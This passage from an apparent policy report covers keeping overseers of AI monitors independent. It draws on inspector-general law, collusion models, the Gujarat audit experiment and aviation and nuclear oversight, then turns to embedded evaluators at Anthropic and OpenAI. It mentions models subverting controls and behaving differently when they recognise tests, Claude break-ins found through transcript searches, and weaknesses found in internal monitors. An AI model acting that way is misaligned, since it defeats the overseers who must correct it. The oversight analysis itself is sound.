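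This constitutional dispute does not affect private companies, so Tamarack's directors could give their overseer a five-year contract that allows dismissal only for listed reasons. A federal department that runs its own AI monitor has less freedom, because a court might strike down the same protection for an executive branch official.

### Reforms that former inspectors general have proposed

In September 2026, a panel of the council's former leaders recommended several changes to the council to preserve inspectors' independence, as Newhouse reported in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026). That November, Lerner argued in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (2026) that inspectors were caught between the executive branch's priorities and their legal independence, and that the debate over how to fix this was reaching a decisive point.

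Reforming the council makes sense because it does more than investigate misconduct. A former Homeland Security inspector general wrote in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs* that it sets professional standards and lets inspectors general present a shared position to Congress. An inspector general under pressure can also turn to colleagues there. But the council draws its leaders from its members, who have already elected Cheryl Mason, a Trump appointee, as chair.

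Brookings' *Who is watching the watchdogs*, also by a former inspector general, describes most inspectors general as exemplary and a few as lacking the skill, temperament or courage for the work. Its recommendations begin with the removal process, which has to protect the capable majority and still allow the others to be removed.

After *Slaughter*, Congress can't count on guaranteed tenure for officials who use executive power. It could add a remedy to the notice rule, such as keeping inspectors general on full pay and access until 30 days after the notice arrives, although the courts might reject even that. It could also give more of the work to its own agencies. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and GAO already does this kind of work. Some expertise would be lost, because inspectors general learn how an agency operates by working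 inside it. Any of these changes would probably need enough votes to override a veto, which Justice Gorsuch warned would be true of attempts to reduce presidents' control of regulation.

### A checklist for whoever oversees an AI monitor

1. Who appoints the overseer? Trump filled some inspectors' posts with former political appointees from the same agencies, even though the law says to choose inspectors without regard to political affiliation. At Tamarack, neither the chief executive nor anyone whose agents the monitor watches should choose the overseer or draw up the list of candidates. Directors with no management role could choose from a list prepared by outsiders.

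2. Who can remove the overseer, and on what grounds? Reyes found an obvious violation in the January 2025 dismissals and still reinstated nobody. A contract should therefore list the grounds for dismissal and also state what happens if the company ignores them. The overseer could keep full pay and access until an outside arbitrator has confirmed the dismissal.

3. Who pays? The White House budget office held back money that Congress had already granted to the inspectors' council. Tamarack could pay for two years in advance, into an account from which it cannot withdraw.

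4. What records can the operator refuse to hand over? The Integrity Committee had a written right to monthly progress reports, but 37 of 90 never arrived and it had no way to compel them. The overseer of an AI monitor should be able to open the logs directly. The agreement should name every exception, and each refusal should go to the board in writing.

5. Who receives the report? The 2024 findings against the Homeland Security inspector general led to no removal, because the committee could only recommend one. A report needs at least one reader who can act on it and has no stake in the result. The overseer should also be able to send it to somebody outside the company, as the same department's inspector general did by writing to Congress in 2026.

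6. Who investigates the overseer? GAO found that one person screened complaints against inspectors general and that the five investigations it examined took between 14 months and almost three and a half years. Tamarack should name an outside investigator before any complaint arises, set a deadline, and have a second person check a sample of the complaints that the first reader rejects. The company's executives should be able to file a complaint but not to decide it.

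## Preventing capture of the overseer

A secure job and a protected budget shield an overseer from punishment, but they don't rule out capture. An overseer can come to serve the operator without being threatened or bribed, and even without consciously deciding to be lenient.

Suppose Tamarack hires an outside firm to check how it runs its monitor. The firm may soften its report because Tamarack pays the bill and could choose a more lenient firm next year. One of its evaluators may hope for a job at Tamarack. The firm may know only what Tamarack's engineers decide to show it. And after a year of working beside those engineers, the evaluators may start to share their view that a missing log is a nuisance somebody will fix eventually. These four routes to capture (payment, career prospects, dependence for information and shared outlook) need different remedies. For example, paying the firm from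 an independent fund would not stop its evaluators from hoping for jobs at Tamarack.

### Stigler's theory and the burden of proof

The most influential theory of capture treats it as the normal result of regulation. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, fixed prices or measures against substitute products, but above all they want the state to keep out new competitors. Voters can't study and vote on every question, so they give wide discretion to representatives, and an organized industry can influence those representatives.

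Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly on short journeys. States tended to allow heavier trucks where the average rail journey was longer, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

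The two-station rule is hard to explain except as a favor to the railroads. The rest of the pattern is weaker evidence, since a legislature that cared only about the public would also have kept heavy trucks off bad roads. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture." But later writers came to identify the article with the idea.

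Many scholars inferred that an industry had captured its regulator just because the industry had benefited. Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that this is not enough evidence, because almost any rule benefits somebody. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to share the railroads' views. Historians have cited the letter as proof that the railroads controlled the commission, but it is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

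Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture only if it shows three things:

- what the public interest requires, in a form that others could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that and toward the industry's interest
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or completely replace the regulation. In their book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common. An overseer that reports half of what it finds may therefore still be worth keeping while somebody reforms it.

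Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Corrosive capture is the greater danger for an AI monitor, because the operator gains most from an overseer that accepts low coverage and old exemptions.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires proof of intent, which they accept may lead them to miss some real capture. The test is better suited to making a public accusation than to designing an overseer. A bank requires two keys to its vault without waiting for a theft, and Tamarack's board likewise doesn't need to prove that anyone set out to influence the evaluators before it changes who pays them.

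### When a favor is worth more than honesty

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) shows how an overseer and the people it checks can profit from a secret agreement. The model has a principal who wants the truth, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on it. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

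If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and paying the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain from hiding the faults and sharing the extra pay. In this extreme case the engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the principal can later observe something related to the true quality, such as customers' complaints, and base the engineer's pay on it.

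A small example shows when a favor would persuade an evaluator to stay silent. An evaluator finds an exemption that a Tamarack manager has hidden. If the evaluator reports it, the manager loses a bonus of *L* = $200,000, and the evaluator's employer pays the evaluator a reward of *B* = $10,000. The manager can instead offer a favor, such as a future consulting contract. Each dollar the manager spends on the favor is worth only *k* = 50 cents to the evaluator, who can't be sure the manager will keep the promise. If the evaluator stays silent, a second inspector still discovers the exemption with probability *p*. The manager then loses the bonus, and the evaluator loses *F* = $300,000 in future earnings.

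The manager will pay at most (1 − *p*)*L*, the bonus that silence can be expected to save. If both care only about average gains, a deal is possible when

*k*(1 − *p*)*L* > *B* + *pF*.

| Chance of a second inspection finding it | Value of a dollar's favor | Most the favor is worth to the evaluator | Value of honesty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 cents | $95,000 | $25,000 | Collusion pays |
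| 20% | 50 cents | $80,000 | $70,000 | Collusion pays |
| 30% | 50 cents | $70,000 | $100,000 | Honesty pays |
| 10% | 20 cents | $36,000 | $40,000 | Honesty pays |

With the 50-cent favor, evaluators do better by being honest once the chance of discovery exceeds 22.5%. Tamarack's board could instead rely on rewards alone, but without a second inspection it would have to pay more than $100,000 for each finding, which would tempt evaluators to invent findings.

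In the last row, the favor is worth less because the two people don't know or trust each other as well. Tirole argues that long relationships help people make secret deals, and that this helps explain why organizations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. His evidence for collusion includes a French sociologist's studies of a public accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly, where supervisors, without needing to be paid for it, mostly sided with their workers and gave management unreliable information.

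An operator can also reward an overseer for not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. To guard against it in AI monitoring, a second inspector must also check systems on which the first reported nothing.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best direct test of these ideas, carried out over two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

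An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its license. Even so, plants in the experiment's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

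- **Random assignment.** The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor.
- **A fixed fee from a common pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
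- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to some plants under the old rules, to test how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

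Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Better auditors joining the program can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. Auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was also lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, since honest reports changed behavior where the plant expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit,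 but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in honesty. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the reduction, and capping the highest readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this payment had a separate effect. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. The rules may also depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers.

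To copy the package, AI companies could pay into a common fund. A body outside the companies would assign an evaluator to each one, set the fee, and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the checks. At that rate, if an evaluator falsified five checks, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was repeated. If they falsified ten, the chance would be 89%. Monitoring records are in one way easier to back-check than pollution, which changes from day to day, because both evaluators can examine the same records if the log team keeps a fixed copy.

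The main difficulty is that few organizations can evaluate an AI company's monitors, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Random assignment achieves little with only two candidates, and the second evaluator may be a friend of the first. Each assignment also gives another group access to sensitive systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's affairs, and these longer assignments would suit AI companies. They tentatively estimated that the Gujarat package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but neither figure applies to AI evaluations, which require much scarcer skills.

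### Does the revolving door weaken oversight?

Overseers who are paid independently may still hope for a later job in the industry they oversee. Critics call the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates the "revolving door." A government lawyer might go easy on a company to please future employers, or pursue it harder to impress them.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes*, tested both possibilities at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third later joined private law firms, according to The New York Times.

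SEC lawyers who left for firms that defend clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers. IR Magazine reported that their cases recovered a larger share of losses as damages, and were more likely to involve criminal proceedings and to name the chief executive as a defendant. The results fit the idea that lawyers use hard cases to show their skill, although deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of favor-seeking among lawyers based in Washington.

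How much the study shows depends largely on whether its measures reflect how hard a lawyer tried. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examines how it measured both job incentives and oversight. The sample also includes only cases the SEC brought, so it can't reveal an investigation that somebody quietly dropped. The SEC's inspector general did find cases in which the revolving door appeared to have helped hold off enforcement, including ones involving the bank Bear Stearns and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, according to POGO's *Revolving Regulators*. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

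*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since later inventors cited them less.

An SEC lawyer builds a reputation in public, against opponents who may later want to hire a tough litigator. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice, and applicants are usually pleased by generous ones. This difference may explain the results. An evaluator who privately decides whether Tamarack's exemptions are acceptable is more like the examiner. Publishing evaluators' findings under their names would give them more to gain from finding problems, but it would also expose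 them to pressure and make them publicly responsible for mistakes.

The usual remedy is a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company, but it needs to cover more than the obvious contacts. When the SEC's former enforcement chief Robert Khuzami joined a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for clients for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that he might still advise them behind the scenes. Tamarack's agreement should bar the company from employing or paying its evaluators in any role for a year or two after they leave, and should require an evaluator's removal from the work as soon as job talks begin.

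Such a ban would discourage some good candidates. Evaluation groups such as METR recruit from the same small field as the AI companies, where a year away from the leading companies is a long time. The fund could pay evaluators during the waiting period, at a cost of one or two years' salary for each departure. A cheaper measure is to review the work of everyone who leaves for an AI company and compare it with the back-checks. This would reveal any pattern like the one at the patent office, but too late to correct the original reports.

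### Bank examiners who worked inside the banks

Some overseers become lenient even without any prospect of a job with those they oversee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams of examiners stationed at the largest banks it supervised. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had missed so much.

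According to Beim's report, examiners deferred too much to the banks, and their colleagues were afraid to contradict superiors. Staff sought agreement before raising a concern, which weakened their findings. One employee told Beim's team about seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

The report rests mainly on interviews, so it is better evidence of how the staff saw their workplace than of what caused the missed risks. It also would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because friendly relations don't show that the banks set out to change the examiners' views. But the examiners' deference would have harmed the public whether or not any banker intended it.

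The problem may have continued after the report. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, alleged that her managers pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and then fired her. Recordings she had secretly made became public in 2014. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

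A shared outlook can also form before anyone starts work. In a ProMarket article, a law scholar traced the careers of SEC enforcement lawyers and found only five on the 2019 staff who had previously represented shareholders suing companies. None of the 2015 staff the scholar identified had left for traditional work of that kind. The scholar suggests that this may be a form of cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the assumptions of one side. Pay and hiring practices could produce the same pattern, so the numbers alone aren't enough to establish cultural capture.

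Tamarack's overseer could guard against a shared outlook by having a reviewer who has never worked with Tamarack's staff read the evidence and reach a separate conclusion. If the two disagree, both versions should go to the board, so that nobody can weaken or drop the finding through negotiation. The overseer should also recruit some people from outside AI, such as fraud examiners and accident investigators. These recruits will misunderstand some systems and raise false alarms, and a second review could add weeks to each report.

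### Boeing employees who approved Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their own aircraft on its behalf. When it assessed the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this program, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 people. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

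The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people.

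A House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the outcome catastrophic, but did not tell the agency. The committee also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of the representatives who answered reported possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

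Capture is only part of the explanation. Boeing could also have deceived an FAA that had no sympathy for it. The agency also had a practical reason to delegate, since it had too few specialists to check every part itself. But because it relied so heavily on Boeing's people, it had few independent ways to notice what they left out. This fits a reply to Stigler on ProMarket, which argues that regulators usually act on what they believe will do good, so it matters where they get their information and why they trust it.

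In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each aircraft manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere. An AI company's overseer also needs to collect its own evidence. It should draw samples directly from the logs, without asking Tamarack's monitoring team to choose them, and employ engineers who can interpret what they find. If Tamarack changes a filter or threshold after the overseer has reviewed it, the approval should lapse until someone has checked the new version. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software changed in this way after its early safety assessment.

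This independence is expensive because the overseer would have to pay enough to compete with AI companies for engineers, and would repeat some work that Tamarack's staff had already done well. It could save money by leaving low-risk checks to the company, as the FAA does, and examining a random sample of them. It should carry out itself any check whose failure could cause serious harm.

### Rotation at nuclear plants and elsewhere

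Rotating overseers makes secret deals harder and brings in people with fresh eyes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They have offices at the plant and can walk through it every day, much as an embedded evaluator could at an AI company. The NRC's long-standing policy has limited each inspector to seven years at one site.

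| Overseer | Usual limit at one place | Who chooses the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental audit firm in Gujarat | 3 years in a row | The plant |
| Lead partner auditing a US public company | 5 years in a row | The same audit firm, which the company pays |
| Lead federal examiner at a large US national bank | 5 years | The regulator |
| NRC resident inspector | 7 years | The regulator |

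Gujarat's three-year limit for audit firms, the shortest in the table, did not prevent widespread false reports. When a firm reached the limit, the plant could hire another lenient one. Rotation protects an overseer's independence only if someone other than the operator chooses the successor.

Rotation also protects only the people who move. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had wanted plants of this type to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001 but had let Davis-Besse run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner. The decision came from senior staff at headquarters, so moving the resident inspectors more often would not have helped.

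Rotation sacrifices expertise. If a new evaluator needs six months to learn Tamarack's systems, they spend a quarter of a two-year posting learning, compared with about 7% of a seven-year posting. This drawback is smaller at Tamarack than at a nuclear plant, because long experience loses value faster there. An AI company may replace its tools several times in a few years, while a nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades.

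Tamarack could have two evaluators serving four-year terms that start two years apart, so that whenever a new one arrived, the other would already have two years' experience. The newcomer would first reopen a random sample of the findings that the departing evaluator had closed, before the remaining evaluator had explained why they were harmless.

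## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors have similar roles, but they are sent by a regulator, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators and negotiates their terms. The first embedded evaluators at the leading AI companies started work in 2026.

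Earlier outside tests mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves around its models, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester who sees only the model cannot check these things. Tests of the model itself may also mislead, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

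### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in full and then attacks it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

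Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching promise on September 12. The open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) also links to statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is much weaker than Amodei's, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor for a week. In November, OpenAI presented its own program as fulfilling the Accord but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, had already objected to the government's reliance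 on self-policing.

Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

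The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter the same day, with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company. They should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.
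2. A company should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, customers' information, privacy and security, and the process must have a time limit.
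4. The company should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and other organizations that do this kind of evaluation, so they would benefit from generous terms. But most of the conditions match lessons from older forms of oversight. The first and fourth, for example, address the dependence that made Gujarat's pollution auditors unreliable.

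### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; Amodei's pledge was for ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
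| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | OpenAI sets access for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat evaluators like colleagues who work on the same risks | Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
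| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential or non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it finds them justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, emphasizes that Anthropic has no veto over the evaluators' reports. The categories of information that can be redacted matter as much, because a company that can't block a report may still be able to remove its substance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists Anthropic's examples of these categories: customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege, and information about model architectures.

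OpenAI gave each of its assessors a separate task. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests or internal use reveal any attempts, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practices on scored tasks. METR will be able to read the monitoring records for that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

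Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce likewise says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

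The first part of that reply is weak because the Forum's conditions had been public for two months by then, and Transluce was planning to describe its access using AEF-1, a more detailed standard from the same Forum. The second part is more plausible, since Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

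Under the most unusual term at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose Apollo were working at Tamarack under the same rule, and an engineer mentioned that the training cluster had been exempt from monitoring since spring. Apollo could ask Tamarack to attest to the exemption, or look for it in the monitor's settings and logs. If Tamarack declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. Readers would then know that Tamarack had refused to confirm something, but might not learn that the refusal concerned a gap in monitoring.

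The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees are sometimes wrong about systems they don't run, and an evaluator who publishes a mistaken remark can harm the company and mislead the public. How much the rule hinders evaluators depends on what else they can read. If they have access to the register of exemptions, they can use the engineer's remark to work out where to look. Otherwise, Tamarack decides whether anyone outside hears what the engineer said.

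The limit on contacts is harder to defend. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But either way the company learns who wants to talk, which may be enough to silence an engineer with bad news about a manager's exemption. Von Arx argued that evaluators discover their blind spots through such conversations. Tamarack could address most of the security concern by briefing all staff on what they must keep from evaluators, such as customers' data, and letting anyone speak to the evaluators in private.

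### Who pays, who chooses the questions and who can end it

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. METR has other funding, and in August it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Neither evaluator would therefore lose a fee by reporting an unwelcome finding.

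Free use of a company's models creates a subtler dependence. METR used its free access mostly to analyze data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluator who uses the company's own model to help read monitoring records relies on that model to report what the records contain. People, or another developer's model, should reread a random sample of the records.

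The commercial partners raise more questions about independence. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it should disclose any other business it does with Anthropic before assessing the company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence, but reporting impartially on a possible buyer is still awkward.

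Control over what evaluators examine can matter more than money. An operator with one badly monitored cluster could give evaluators complete access to every other cluster and receive an honest, favorable report. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it a wide choice of subjects, because it can publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within the one training run covered by the agreement. Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Every evaluator should have the right to publish this information, because a list of refusals shows readers where the evaluator wanted to look.

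The pilots at OpenAI end after a few weeks or months unless OpenAI agrees to continue. During its pilot, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. Amodei promised ongoing access at Anthropic, but Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has there. Tamarack could make withdrawal harder by signing a contract of at least two years and agreeing to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

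### What METR found about Anthropic's monitoring

METR's most critical finding about monitoring came from a review that began before the new terms. On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues published their assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

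If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will rise as they improve unless monitoring and training improve too. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

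Outsiders can't check that last judgment because they can't read the examples behind it. It is still more credible than praise from the same reviewers would be, since Anthropic could have vetoed the review and had no reason to want that judgment included. The larger weakness is that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not read the logs or count the exemptions themselves. They learned that the internal report was less flattering than Anthropic's public account of its monitoring, but could not test whether the internal report was complete.

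Anthropic's own experience offers some evidence of what deeper access can reveal. In July, its staff searched for break-ins by Claude models and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

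Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it had to assemble the records for an outsider and they were less complete than it had believed. An operator may therefore discover its own gaps by preparing records for an evaluator, whatever the evaluator later does with the records. In separate exercises during 2026, METR staff stress-tested the internal monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses at both.

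### How much the public could check

METR's November 5 assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not concern monitors, but it shows how much an evaluator with deep access may have to leave out. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing, benchmarks and the use of AI.

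They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

This work revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In an unpublished version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July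 models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind these conclusions, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

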